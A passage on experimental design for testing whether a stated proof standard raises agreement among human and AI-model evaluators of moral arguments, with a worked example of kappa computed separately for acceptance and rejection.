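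A suitable experiment would need at least three groups. The first would decide whether each argument gave enough support for its conclusion, with no definition of "enough". The second would apply a stated standard, such as clear and convincing support, with an explanation of what that means for a moral claim. The third would get instructions as long as the second group's but no standard, because reading more instructions might make people more careful. Every group should have the same burden of proof, so that differences between the groups reflect only the standard.

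The arguments should have reasons on both sides and differ clearly in strength. Otherwise evaluators could agree just because their standards were so lax or so strict that they accepted or rejected everything. Researchers could write several versions of the kidney argument, varying, for example, whether it includes good evidence that payment attracts donors and whether it replies to the objection about exploitation. If evaluators agreed but were no more likely to accept the better-supported versions, they would not be judging whether the support was sufficient.

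The study should measure chance-corrected agreement separately for acceptance and rejection, which requires giving evaluators more than two possible answers. Suppose two evaluators must either accept or reject each of 100 arguments. They both accept 5 and both reject 85, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree 90% of the time, but only half of each evaluator's acceptances match the other's, compared with 94% of their rejections. Correcting for chance hides this difference, because both figures become 0.44, the same as the overall kappa.

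Evaluators should therefore say whether the argument establishes the claim, establishes its denial, or establishes neither. Researchers could then calculate one kappa for the first answer against the other two, and another for the second against the other two. The two kappas can differ, since evaluators might agree well about which arguments show that the law should permit something, but poorly about which show that it should not.

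Kappa also changes with the share of arguments that evaluators accept, so the researchers should report that share and the raw agreement for each group. The standard would look more useful if kappa rose while evaluators still gave all three answers.

The evaluators should include both people and AI models, and the researchers should measure agreement among people, among models, and between the two groups. The models should come from different developers, since several runs of one model aren't independent evaluators. Each evaluator should record how much weight they give the main reasons before learning which proof standard to use. If agreement didn't improve, these weights would help show whether the evaluators ignored the standard or applied it to very different views of the argument.
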